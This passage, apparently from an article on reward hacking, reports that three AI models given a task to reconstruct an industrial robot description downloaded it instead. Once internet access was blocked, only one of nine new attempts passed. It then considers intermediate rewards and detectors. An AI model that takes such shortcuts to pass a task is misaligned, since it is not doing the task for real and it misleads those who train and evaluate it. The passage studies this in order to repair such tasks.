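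Closing a shortcut can also leave an agent with very little reward to learn from. In another task that Luo and colleagues repaired, agents had to reconstruct a description of an industrial robot, but three models had downloaded it instead. After the researchers blocked internet access, each model made three new attempts, and only one attempt passed. An agent training on the repaired task would rarely succeed at first, so designers might add rewards for intermediate steps, each of which would need a tested detector.
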